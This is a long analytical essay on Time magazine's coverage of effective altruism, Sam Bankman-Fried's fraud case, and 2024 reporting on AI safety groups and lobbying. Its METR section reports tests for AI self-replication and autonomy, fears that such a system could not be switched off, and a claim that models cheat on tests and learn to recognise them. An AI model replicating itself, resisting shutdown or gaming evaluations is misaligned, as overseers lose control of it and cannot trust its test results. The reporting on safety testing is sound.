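# Time magazine's coverage of effective altruism and AI safety in 2024

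## Effective altruism and Time's coverage of it before 2024

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, then donate or choose careers accordingly. It took shape around 2009, largely among philosophers and students at Oxford, and at first focused mainly on global poverty. Over the next decade, many of its leaders came to see reducing risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a leading cause. Its donors began to fund AI safety, meaning research and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them.

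Time put effective altruism (EA) on its cover in August 2022. That November, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX wiped out the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, EA's most famous donor. In 2023 Time investigated sexual harassment in the movement and, separately, the warnings its leaders had received about Bankman-Fried. It also published extensively on AI, including some coverage of people with ties to EA.

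### How the movement came to fund AI safety

Effective altruism draws on a moral argument that the philosopher Peter Singer made in a 1972 essay, before the movement existed. If you ought to ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, Singer argued, you ought equally to give up the price of a new outfit to save a child you will never see. Time's cover story *Want to Do More Good?* (Naina Bajekal, 2022) described how two Oxford philosophers influenced by Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, built organizations around such ideas. Ord had pledged more than half of his future earnings to charity, and MacAskill, then a 22-year-old graduate student, offered to help him find others like him. In 2009 they launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit named for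 the number of working hours in a career. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) followed in 2012 as an umbrella organization for both.

Effective altruists compare causes by scale (how much good could come of working on a problem), solvability, and neglectedness (how few resources other people already devote to it). They tend to avoid popular causes because an extra dollar does less there. Neglectedness also helps explain the turn to AI. People who don't exist yet can't vote or spend money, so governments and markets have little reason to look after them, and there could be trillions of them. Threats to humanity's whole future therefore score very high on both scale and neglectedness. MacAskill uses the term longtermism for the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. He lists advanced AI among the main threats, along with engineered pathogens,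 nuclear weapons and climate change.

Solvability is the weak point of this argument. A charity evaluator can estimate how many deaths a malaria programme averts, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a research grant prevented. Bajekal reported that some members had also worried that the urgent suffering that had drawn them in would be overlooked. Outsiders had begun to notice the shift too. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) described the case of Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 on pandemic preparedness and economic growth and lost the primary. Locals hardly knew Flynn, the television advertising was expensive, and many suspected that crypto money was behind the campaign.

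By then the movement was rich. Bajekal reported that foundations aligned with EA gave more than $600 million in publicly listed grants in 2021, about four times what they had given five years earlier. The vast majority of the new wealth came from Dustin Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are the main funders of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). Bankman-Fried, after meeting MacAskill in 2012, had set out to earn a fortune in order to give it away. Together the two men were worth more than $26 billion, compared with the Ford Foundation's endowment of $16 billion. Smaller donors included the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, whom Wikipedia's article *Effective altruism* lists as a supporter of some EA causes.

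Open Philanthropy distributed more than $440 million in 2021. A third went to global health and development and 28%, or about $123 million, to longtermist work. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and within four months had committed more than $130 million, most of it to longtermist work. This was roughly as much as Open Philanthropy had spent on longtermist work in all of 2021, so longtermist projects stood to lose far more than malaria charities when FTX failed.

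### The August 2022 cover story

Bajekal's article appeared on August 10, 2022, under the cover line "How to Do More Good", and Time labeled it as opinion in its Ideas section. Bajekal, an executive editor at the magazine who later joined Coefficient Giving, disclosed her own involvement in effective altruism. She had found 80,000 Hours as a student, signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2014 when she got her first internship at Time, and was giving about 15% of her pretax income, mostly to charities that effective altruists recommend. She said she had never attended an EA event or met any of the movement's key figures before reporting the story.

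Bajekal defended the movement as asking a lot of people without requiring them to be saints. She quoted Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy: "You can have a lot of impact without becoming a radical ascetic." She contrasted this with a 2015 argument by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan that effective altruism either demands the most good possible, which would overturn our daily lives, or asks us only to make things better, which every decent person already believes we should do. Bajekal replied that a norm of giving 10% falls somewhere in between. She also reported the complaint that the movement is comfortable with existing power structures and so leaves large institutions alone, and noted that its typical member was a white man in his 20s.

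Still, the piece is admiring. MacAskill first appears in a grocery aisle, agonising over whether buying a cheaper cereal could save someone's life, and Bajekal closes by deciding that the future he hopes for "seems worth trying" for. She treats Bankman-Fried only as a source of money, and her reference to him links to Time's 2022 list of the world's 100 most influential people, which included him. MacAskill did tell her, three months before Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed, that he worried about depending on billionaires and that people had misused the ideas of every past moral movement.

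AI would soon become the main reason journalists wrote about effective altruism, but it is a minor topic in Bajekal's article. She listed it among the threats to the future that MacAskill sees, and among Open Philanthropy's causes, alongside South Asian air quality and farm-animal welfare. MacAskill also mentioned AI safety as a field that gets far less money than foreign aid.

Effective altruists were delighted with Bajekal's piece, which MacAskill called "beautiful, inspiring, and deeply emotionally resonant for me". A member posting as TW123 (2022) shared it on the movement's online forum in *Cover story on EA in Time magazine*. One reader there praised a recent run of nuanced coverage in mainstream outlets, and another credited MacAskill's publicists, as he had a book coming out.

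### The harassment investigation

Time's tone was entirely different six months later, when it published *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* on February 3, 2023. The full headline also refers to a toxic culture of sexual harassment and abuse. Seven women connected to the movement described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. It checked the women's accounts against those of other people involved in the incidents and people the women had confided in soon afterwards, and against documents and screenshots from the time.

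Keerthana Gopalakrishnan said that men at informal gatherings had tried three times in one year to talk her into joining a polyamorous group, and shamed or pressed her when she refused. Another woman flew to Britain for a job interview that an influential figure had arranged, and found she was expected to sleep at his home. There, she said, he told her he needed to masturbate before seeing her. Sonia Joseph was 22 and starting out in AI research when she met a prominent man in the field who had EA connections. Over dinner, she said, he argued that "pedophilic relationships" between very young women and older men were a good way to pass on knowledge. Her roommate confirmed that Joseph had told her about it.

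The women partly blamed EA itself. It was more than 70% male, and the same few people often controlled jobs, grants and social life. Polyamory was common, though Time's only figure was one former EA data scientist's guess of about 30%. Several women also thought that EA's habit of calm calculation made complaints easier to dismiss. Time's best evidence for this came from a shared house in San Francisco, where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. Two women there accused the man who co-led the house of sexual misconduct, which he denied. The residents discussed the accusations in a shared document, where one of them reasoned that if between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, the chance of living with someone who had "done something horrible" was between 27% and 96%. The arithmetic is right for about 31 housemates picked at random, but it leaves out the accusations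 the house had to decide about.

The main institutional reply came from Julia Wise of CEA, whom Bajekal had written about the summer before. Wise acknowledged reports of harassment and said she had handled roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to more serious allegations. She doubted that the movement was the cause and asked how one could tell "a community problem" from "a Bay Area problem." EA has no membership roll or formal complaints process, so she thought nobody could say whether misconduct was more common in it than elsewhere.

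Wise was right about the statistics, because seven corroborated accounts can't establish a rate. They do show that the incidents happened and that people handled some of them badly. But the women's complaint about the response doesn't depend on a rate. After Gopalakrishnan wrote on the forum in November 2022 that the culture was hostile to women, one commenter called her post "bigoted" against polyamorous people and another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment". She took the post down. Rochelle Shen, who ran an event space close to the movement, said its members wanted "to keep it all in the family".

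The article upset some members of the community. In *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), published by Future Perfect, Vox's section on doing good, a writer who identified with the community called the stories "horrifying and infuriating" and asked what had to change. Another person posted *A statement and an apology* (2023) about an episode that Time's article described in one paragraph, and added in December that months of reflection had changed their perspective on many things.

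### AI coverage without the movement's name

As Time's reporting on EA became more negative, its interest in AI risk grew. In March 2023 it published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom it called an "AI safety advocate", and reporters raised the essay at a White House press briefing. Time asked on a cover that spring whether AI could mean the end of humanity. In September it published the first TIME100 AI, a list of the 100 people it judged most influential in the field. Bajekal led the project. Time's editor in chief, Sam Jacobs (2023), explained the choices in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*. The article disclosed that Time's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI companies. It does not mention effective altruism.

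Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, has the clearest EA link on the list. EA Forum's *Paul Christiano* describes him as a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy. The full list, which the Daily Tribune of Manila reprinted, also includes others known for work on AI risk: Yudkowsky, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Stuart Russell, and Jan Leike of OpenAI. The movement cares about AI risk, but working on it doesn't by itself make them part of the movement. In its entry on Whittlestone, Time divided people who think about AI risk into two camps, based on how much they believe in the technology's power and trust the companies building it, and put her in neither.

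Time named the movement again in November 2023, after the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17. He got his job back five days later. OpenAI was a business controlled by a nonprofit board, and two of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had EA connections. Within days Time ran a long account reporting that Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and that McCauley sat on the boards of 80,000 Hours and Effective Ventures, another EA nonprofit. It defined effective altruism as "a pseudo-philosophical movement that seeks to donate money to head off existential risks". This is a poor definition, since Open Philanthropy had spent more in 2021 on global health than on longtermist work, by the figures in Time's own cover story. The wording may not be Time's own, because the article has no Time byline and follows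 the style of a financial news agency, with company names such as "Microsoft Corp." and "Quora Inc."

Time's staff writers handled the same events differently. In *Who Is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's New CEO?*, Will Henshall (2023) named Toner and McCauley and mentioned Shear's fears about existential risk, but did not mention EA. BNN Bloomberg's profile of Shear reported that he had ties to the "sometimes controversial" movement. In December, Bajekal and Billy Perrigo (2023) profiled Altman at length in *2023 CEO of the Year*, after interviewing more than 20 people in his circle. They introduced Toner as an expert in AI policy and McCauley as a technology entrepreneur and Rand Corporation scientist, and also did not mention effective altruism.

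There is a decent argument for leaving out the two directors' connections to effective altruism. People familiar with the board's discussions told Bajekal and Perrigo that the directors had stopped trusting Altman. They said he once falsely told a director that a colleague wanted Toner gone. Shear also said publicly that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. If that is right, the directors' philosophy explains little. But sources close to the board had some reason to play down ideology, and Bajekal and Perrigo reported speculation about "an ideological dispute" without telling readers what the ideology might be. A sentence on the directors' connections would have let readers judge for themselves.

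Other outlets focused on the connection. Jeff John Roberts's (2023) article in Fortune was headlined *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, and Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted that the movement's reputation had "cratered" along with Bankman-Fried's fortunes. An OpenAI spokesman told reporters that none of the company's directors were effective altruists. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* countered that McCauley sat with MacAskill on a British EA board. A person can govern a movement's charities without identifying with the movement, but by the end of 2023 a company also had reason to deny any association with it.

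At the start of 2024, Time's readers knew effective altruism by name mainly from Bankman-Fried, who was awaiting sentencing, and from the women's accounts of February 2023. The admiring cover had appeared 17 months earlier. Meanwhile, the magazine had described people with links to the movement who worked on AI as policy experts, founders and influential thinkers, usually without mentioning EA.

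## The Bankman-Fried case, from Time's 2023 investigation to the March 2024 sentencing

On March 15, 2023, Charlotte Alter followed her harassment investigation for Time with a second long article on the movement, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. Alter reported that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had told some of EA's most senior figures in 2018 and 2019 that he was dishonest. The movement later took tens of millions of dollars from him anyway. In March 2024, a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. At the hearing, the defence and the prosecution drew opposite conclusions from his love of calculation.

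### The revolt at Alameda

Bankman-Fried started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in the fall of 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA. They meant to donate half the profits to EA causes, and many executives planned to give away most of their salaries. "Almost everyone who came on in those early days was an EA," Naia Bouscal, a former software engineer at the firm, told Alter. The starting money also came from EA donors, with Luke Ding, a former currency trader, investing $6 million and Jaan Tallinn lending cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

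Alameda ran into problems within months. "We didn't know how much money we actually had," Bouscal said. The firm had no clear record of its trades, and Bankman-Fried kept pushing for more while spending heavily from the money it traded with. Three former employees said he had inappropriate romantic relationships with subordinates. Early executives believed he had agreed to a 40% stake in the company, but two people said he had registered himself as its sole owner.

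In early April 2018, four executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley, California. They offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive, and said they would quit if he didn't. Two people who were there said he sat in silence, then got up and left. He refused the next day. All four resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

Alter read the document that the executives had prepared for the meeting. In it, they accused Bankman-Fried of "gross negligence", of "misreporting numbers" and of failing to tell investors about poor results. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. They also thought he had inflated the expected value of adding new exchanges. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and effective altruists rely on it to compare ways of doing good.

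They were trying to force him out, so their document gives only one side. But they wrote it more than four years before FTX collapsed, so hindsight can't have influenced it, and they quit when he stayed.

### What the movement's leaders heard

In the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three leading effective altruists. One was MacAskill, whom at least three people warned personally. The others were Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran the FTX Future Fund, and Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Alter's sources said Mac Aulay raised concerns about Bankman-Fried's honesty, his manoeuvres to control the whole company and his relationships with subordinates.

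The evidence on how the leaders reacted is thinner. In emails that Alter read, someone wrote that MacAskill had dismissed worries about Bankman-Fried as "rumor". Bouscal was with Mac Aulay at Stockholm airport in late 2018 while Mac Aulay spoke to MacAskill by phone, and recalled that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side" and "basically threatened Tara". But Bouscal is a close friend and former partner of Mac Aulay, and "basically" makes it unclear what MacAskill said. A senior member of the movement told Alter that some leaders already distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics at CEA. That may explain why they discounted her complaints, but others complained too.

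By the end of 2018, the leaders were debating whether Bankman-Fried should stay on CEA's board, and he left it in 2019. One person told Alter that CEA ran an internal investigation that year and that MacAskill did part of the work. CEA never explained the departure to Time.

MacAskill kept supporting Bankman-Fried. In a 2022 podcast interview, he called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam". When Elon Musk was buying Twitter that year, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" Meanwhile, the FTX Future Fund gave away more than $160 million in less than nine months. About $33 million went to organizations connected to MacAskill, including $13.9 million to CEA and $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, where he sat on the advisory board.

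MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer Time's detailed questions, citing an independent investigation that had begun in December 2022. Karnofsky did not respond.

Alter did not claim that any of them knew about a fraud. Her sources had not warned of specific crimes or foreseen anything on the scale of FTX, and prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, after the revolt at Alameda. Still, the complaints resemble what came later. Bouscal described a firm that kept its money in "one pool", and the Securities and Exchange Commission later alleged that Bankman-Fried had not meaningfully separated Alameda's funds from those of FTX's customers. A charity might reasonably accept money from a founder with messy accounts and angry former colleagues, but it is much harder to defend vouching for his character to Musk after several of those colleagues had called him a liar.

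Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) had made some of this history public within days of FTX's collapse. Alter's article added a detailed account of the revolt and named the leaders who had heard the warnings.

Effective altruists received the article better than they had the harassment investigation, and some who had called the earlier piece misleading thought this one was basically right. Online, they argued about how alarming Alameda should have looked in 2018. Some pointed out that many successful founders are ruthless and chaotic at first, so leaders could have taken the revolt for an ordinary start-up quarrel. A former employee replied that many of those who left had worked at start-ups before and had said at the time that this was different. Others wanted MacAskill and Beckstead off the boards of EA charities. One member suspected that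 journalists enjoyed exposing moralists' failings, though that doesn't fit well with Time's admiring cover seven months earlier.

### The sentence

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. On March 28, 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to pay $11 billion. A probation officer had recommended 100 years, prosecutors had asked for 40 to 50, and the defence had asked for no more than six and a half. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024), his lawyer Marc Mukasey called the 100-year recommendation "grotesque" and "barbaric".

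The two sides disagreed most over how much money people had lost. The government put the total at $10 billion or more, while the defence put it at zero because FTX's bankruptcy estate might be able to repay everyone. Some of Alameda's investments had done very well. It had put $500 million into the AI company Anthropic, and by early 2024 that stake was worth an estimated $1.4 billion. Molly White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried*, which reported from the hearing, says Kaplan rejected the defence's argument entirely. He said that a thief who bets his loot in Las Vegas and wins doesn't earn a shorter sentence by using the winnings to repay his victims.

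Kaplan also found that Bankman-Fried had lied under oath at his trial, including when he said he didn't know until the fall of 2022 that Alameda had spent FTX customers' deposits. The federal sentencing guidelines assign points to the features of a crime. Bankman-Fried scored 60, on a scale that stops at 43, which corresponds to life in prison. But Kaplan doubted that the points for financial losses had any empirical basis, and said they did not bind him. White thought Kaplan's views on how well very long sentences work may have spared Bankman-Fried the 40 years that prosecutors wanted. Bankman-Fried's lawyers confirmed that day that he would appeal, and White expected the conviction and the sentence to stand.

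### Altruism as a defence, and as a reason for prison

The defence made Bankman-Fried's good intentions part of its case. Bloomberg Law's *SBF's Letters of Support Do Little to Sway Judge at Sentencing* (2024) counted more than two dozen letters from family and friends, which described a well-meaning nerd who had trouble feeling pleasure. CoinDesk (2024) reported that fellow effective altruists were among the writers. His mother, Barbara Fried, told the judge that he had chosen a job at the trading firm Jane Street to give more away. She wrote that he donated over half his earnings during his three years there, and that his parents learned of it only from a friend. Fortune (2024) contrasted this with his later use of Alameda's profits, which went into building FTX instead of to charity.

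At the hearing, Mukasey described Bankman-Fried as an "awkward math nerd" who "speaks in expected value calculations", loves animals and cares nothing for possessions. He said his client acted on math rather than malice, unlike "ruthless" financial criminals who set out each morning to hurt people.

The prosecutor, Nicolas Roos, used the defence's own portrait of Bankman-Fried against it. He told the court that if Bankman-Fried believed the sums favoured another crime, "he would do it again." This is a serious argument. Someone who steals out of greed may stop once he has enough or becomes frightened of prison, but someone who thinks enough good can outweigh a theft has no such stopping point and will weigh prison as one more harm. Roos didn't have to show that the portrait was true, however, and prosecutors had instead blamed "unmatched greed and hubris" in their written submission, which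 MPR News (2024) quoted.

Judge Kaplan also feared that Bankman-Fried would offend again, but his reason was plainer. He thought Bankman-Fried was persistent and "a great marketing guy". He also thought Bankman-Fried had made his political donations to gain influence, and called his public support for crypto regulation "an act". After the collapse, Bankman-Fried had agreed with the journalist Kelsey Piper that his talk of good regulation was "just PR".

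### What Time published in 2024

Time showed little interest in Bankman-Fried as the sentencing approached. Its technology page listed 16 articles dated March 8 to March 25, 2024, and none was about him. At least half were about AI. One of these, published a week before the hearing, was Henshall's profile of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Time returned to Bankman-Fried on August 6 with an excerpt from *Cryptomania*, a book by its technology correspondent Andrew R. Chow. The excerpt does not mention effective altruism. It also ran in the August 26 print issue as *Sam Bankman-Fried's D.C. charm offensive*.

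Chow describes there how Bankman-Fried sought influence in Washington. Bankman-Fried told Congress under oath that FTX had a $250 million fund to absorb customers' losses, but the figure was fake, generated by a bit of code. He and his brother Gabe set up a nonprofit called Guarding Against Pandemics and an affiliated political committee, to which he gave $27 million. At first the committee backed candidates who seemed equipped to prevent pandemics. Later it gave money to people who were going to win anyway, so that they would owe the brothers a favour. Bankman-Fried and other senior FTX executives gave money to 196 members of Congress. Chow calls this approach "nihilist" and concludes that Bankman-Fried wanted only power.

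That may be right, but the story is incomplete without the movement. Preventing pandemics was one of EA's main causes, so a reader who knew of the connection could ask whether the committee was sincere at first. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty to fraud, testified that Bankman-Fried thought small donations could buy "very high returns in terms of influence". Effective altruists compare charities in much the same way, by the return on each dollar.

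Chow's book does cover effective altruism. On September 2, Fortune published another excerpt, *Behind the scenes of how 'effective altruism' went to die*, about life at FTX's headquarters in the Bahamas. The excerpt in Time, Chow's own magazine, came from the Washington chapter and did not include his reporting on the movement. Time probably preferred that chapter because it was an election year.

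### Whether he represented the movement

When FTX collapsed, MacAskill said that Bankman-Fried had deceived the movement along with everyone else. If Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, MacAskill wrote, "he betrayed me, just as he betrayed his customers". Critics have argued instead that Bankman-Fried took the movement's ideas to their conclusion. *Stealing the Future*, a later book on the case, treats effective altruism as the cause of the fraud. A Lawfare reviewer concluded that the book fails to show that the movement was the dominant influence on Bankman-Fried.

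Alter's evidence is awkward for MacAskill, who had persuaded Bankman-Fried to earn money in order to give it away and kept recommending him despite being told repeatedly that his friend was untrustworthy. Bankman-Fried also sat on CEA's board and started his firm with staff and money from the movement. Its leaders had presented him as one of their own, whatever he believed in private.

The same evidence counts against blaming effective altruism's ideas for the fraud. Alameda's early staff were nearly all effective altruists, and about half of them quit when Bankman-Fried refused to step down. Those who left wanted proper accounts and honest reports to investors, and they saw nothing in their philosophy that excused him from either. If believing in EA led naturally to fraud, it's hard to see why so many believers objected to much smaller offences.

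Chow's account of the Bahamas suggests a narrower way the ideas may have done harm. Christine Chew, a financial analyst, joined FTX in 2021 because she believed in effective altruism and in Bankman-Fried. She lived in a $6.75 million apartment, and he had a $30 million penthouse in the same resort. She told herself that the luxury cost almost nothing compared with what the company earned. Many effective altruists at FTX, including Bankman-Fried, had also stopped donating from their pay because they thought it better to invest the money and give more later. Chew eventually noticed that this looked exactly like how a trader who cared only about money would behave. Waiting to give isn't fraud and can be sensible, but it removed the one visible sign, regular donations, by which colleagues could have told whether he was still committed to giving.

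## Safety organisations and AI lobbying in Time's 2024 reporting

Time profiled the testing nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) a week before Bankman-Fried's sentencing. Over the next six months it also profiled the AI company Anthropic, counted the organizations lobbying Congress on AI, and covered the fight over an AI safety bill in California. Organizations that effective altruism's donors had funded appear throughout this coverage. The Anthropic profile names the movement, but the METR profile, the lobbying article and three pieces on the California bill do not.

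### METR and the tests that weren't ready

*Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (Henshall, 2024) introduced METR through its 26-year-old founder, Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI in 2022 after three years as a researcher. She thought a neutral outsider should develop safety tests, and expected to press for safety more effectively from outside the company. She started alone, and by March 2024 METR had 20 staff and had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government.

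METR first tested for self-replication. A model with this ability could earn money and buy computing power to run more copies of itself, spreading across the internet. METR later broadened its tests to cover autonomy, a model's ability to navigate the internet and carry out complex tasks without supervision. Barnes said these tests needed less specialist knowledge than tests for biological dangers. She also worried that nobody could simply turn off a system that acted fully independently.

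To get the best performance from the models, the researchers searched for the most effective prompts, supplied useful tools, and trained the models further on relevant skills, such as searching through many files. If a model with this help still came nowhere near replicating itself, METR was fairly confident that it couldn't do so after release, and that a slightly stronger model couldn't either. The models of early 2024 did badly. Barnes said it was hard to be confident that models wouldn't gain this ability within five years, and she expected METR to become less sure of its verdicts as models improved.

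Governments were already relying on such tests. Fifteen companies had promised the White House that they would test new models for self-replication, and the European Union's AI Act required safety tests of the most powerful systems. But METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told Henshall that "the evals [evaluations] are not ready." He doubted that the tests would be accurate enough within a year, and AI would keep advancing in the meantime. An official at the US AI Safety Institute and a researcher at OpenAI made similar admissions. One difficulty is that METR's failure to get a dangerous behaviour out of a model doesn't prove that nobody else could.

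Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, warned that METR and others could be complicit in "safetywashing" by helping companies justify dangerous work with tests that fell far short of guaranteeing safety. "You shouldn't build policy on this," he said, because companies and lobbyists would exaggerate early scientific results. He also questioned METR's independence. Barnes had worked at OpenAI, and companies did not have to let METR test anything, so a critical tester risked losing access.

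Barnes agreed that it would be best to stop building ever-larger models until people understood the risks. But nobody was stopping, and she thought a flawed testing plan that a company could improve was better than no plan. OpenAI and Anthropic had published plans, while Meta, Cohere and Mistral had not. METR made its staff sell any financial interests in companies developing the kinds of system it tested. Barnes wanted governments to require companies to grant access. Painter said METR's work was, for now, better understood as a research collaboration than as outside oversight.

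This is a good defence of METR, since people who tell a national magazine that their tests aren't ready are unlikely to be giving false reassurance. But it doesn't answer Leahy's worry about how companies and politicians would use the results. METR still tests leading models in 2026, and testers in its field still depend on companies choosing to give them access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that testers "have to stay on [the companies'] good side". Chan added that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them.

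Dan Hendrycks, executive director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), told Henshall that voluntary testing couldn't be relied on, whoever did it. He thought the focus on tests had distracted from "real governance things", such as international cooperation and laws making AI companies liable for the damage their models cause. A liability law gives a company a reason to guard against dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for, because the company pays if the harm occurs. Barnes largely agreed with Hendrycks, saying that evaluations shouldn't be the only AI safety work.

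Henshall reported where Barnes used to work and what shares her staff couldn't hold, but he named no donors, including METR's. METR had begun as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks's centre had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022, as Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. With these facts, readers could have seen that Barnes and Hendrycks were arguing about tactics within a small, closely connected field.

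Naming METR's donors would also have helped readers judge Leahy's point about independence. It is in a tester's favour to be funded by donations, because it then needs the companies' cooperation but not their money. But some of the main donors to AI safety had a stake in the industry. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies METR worked with.

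### Anthropic's ties to the movement

Time did discuss such connections when it profiled Anthropic that spring. Dario Amodei and six other former senior OpenAI staff founded the company, which makes the chatbot Claude, in early 2021. For *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo spent three days at its headquarters and interviewed Amodei and nine senior employees. He wrote that Anthropic had held back its first chatbot in 2022 for more safety testing, and that OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Anthropic had since promised not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards. Amodei hoped this would start a "race to the top", in which competitors would copy the promise and governments would eventually make it binding.

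Perrigo spent a full paragraph on effective altruism, which he defined as a philosophy and movement that aims to do the most good by using quantitative methods. This is much fairer than the "pseudo-philosophical" label Time had run six months earlier. He wrote that several of Anthropic's first employees and funders had ties to the movement, and that its early investors included Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. He judged that these ties probably went deeper than at rival companies but seemed to have weakened as Anthropic grew to more than 500 people. A company spokesperson said that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had ever identified as an effective altruist, though both were "clearly sympathetic" to some of the movement's ideas.

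Perrigo also reported that a group of investors bought most of Bankman-Fried's $500 million stake in Anthropic in March 2024, the month he was sentenced. FTX's bankruptcy estate, which had a mandate to repay the people Bankman-Fried had defrauded, kept the rest.

The spokesperson's statement is narrow, because people can be close to a movement without calling themselves members. Politico had reported the previous October that Daniela Amodei was married to Holden Karnofsky, the former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and that Dario Amodei had once been his roommate. Karnofsky was also one of the three leaders who, according to Time's 2023 investigation, had heard early warnings about Bankman-Fried. Another Open Philanthropy official, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023. Perrigo did not mention these connections or the warnings to Karnofsky.

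These personal ties are relevant to Perrigo's criticism of Anthropic's Long Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and can elect some of its board. At the time they could elect one of the five directors, and this was due to rise to three by November. Perrigo described the members as experts in international development, AI safety and national security, but objected that power still lay with "a small, unaccountable group". If so, it matters who the members are, and one of the first five was Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, whom Politico called "a luminary in the effective altruist community".

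Even so, Perrigo told readers more than Time's other writers did that year. He said where Anthropic's early funding came from, included the company's response, and disclosed that Salesforce, run by Time's owner Marc Benioff, had also invested in it.

### Counting the lobbyists

In April 2024, *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024; title from the print version) reported that 158 organizations had lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2022 and 451 in 2023, according to data from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. Of those lobbying in 2023, 334 had not lobbied on AI before. They included OpenAI and Anthropic, but also the payment company Visa, the main American federation of trade unions, the civil rights organization NAACP, and Yale University.

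OpenSecrets counts an organization if the words "artificial intelligence" or "AI" appear in the lobbying disclosure forms it must file every quarter. The near-tripling therefore includes both new lobbyists and existing ones who added AI to their subjects. Two congressional staffers told Henshall that they were meeting roughly as many lobbyists as before, but that AI now came up far more often. The count also varies a little between reports. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* gave OpenSecrets' figure for 2023 as 460.

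The spending figures are harder to interpret because each organization reports one total for all its lobbying, so outsiders can't tell how much went on AI rather than on subjects such as tax or privacy. Amazon, Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying in 2023. The Mozilla Foundation spent $120,000, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy group affiliated with Hendrycks's centre, spent $80,000.

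Amazon's total lobbying spending was more than 125 times the Action Fund's, but that ratio can't be applied to AI alone, because almost all of the Action Fund's lobbying presumably concerned AI and most of Amazon's may not have. Still, if Amazon had devoted 1% of its total to AI, it would have spent over $100,000, more than the Action Fund's whole lobbying budget. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, guessed that the big companies spent five to ten times as much as civil society and universities. He works for one of the outspent groups, but he also pointed out that the legal definition of lobbying covers only direct discussion of specific laws or regulations. Companies can spend a great deal on influencing politicians in other ways.

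Henshall's main finding came from interviews. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly called for regulation, and Microsoft's president wanted a licensing system for powerful AI. But in private meetings with congressional offices, companies tended to ask for permissive or voluntary rules, according to several people who were present or familiar with the meetings. These critics mostly spoke anonymously, and Henshall didn't say which companies had asked for what. Divyansh Kaushik, of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, had less access to the meetings but took a more charitable view, saying he thought most companies were trying to strengthen national security or the economy.

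### The fellows in Congress

Six months earlier, Politico had reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators led work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

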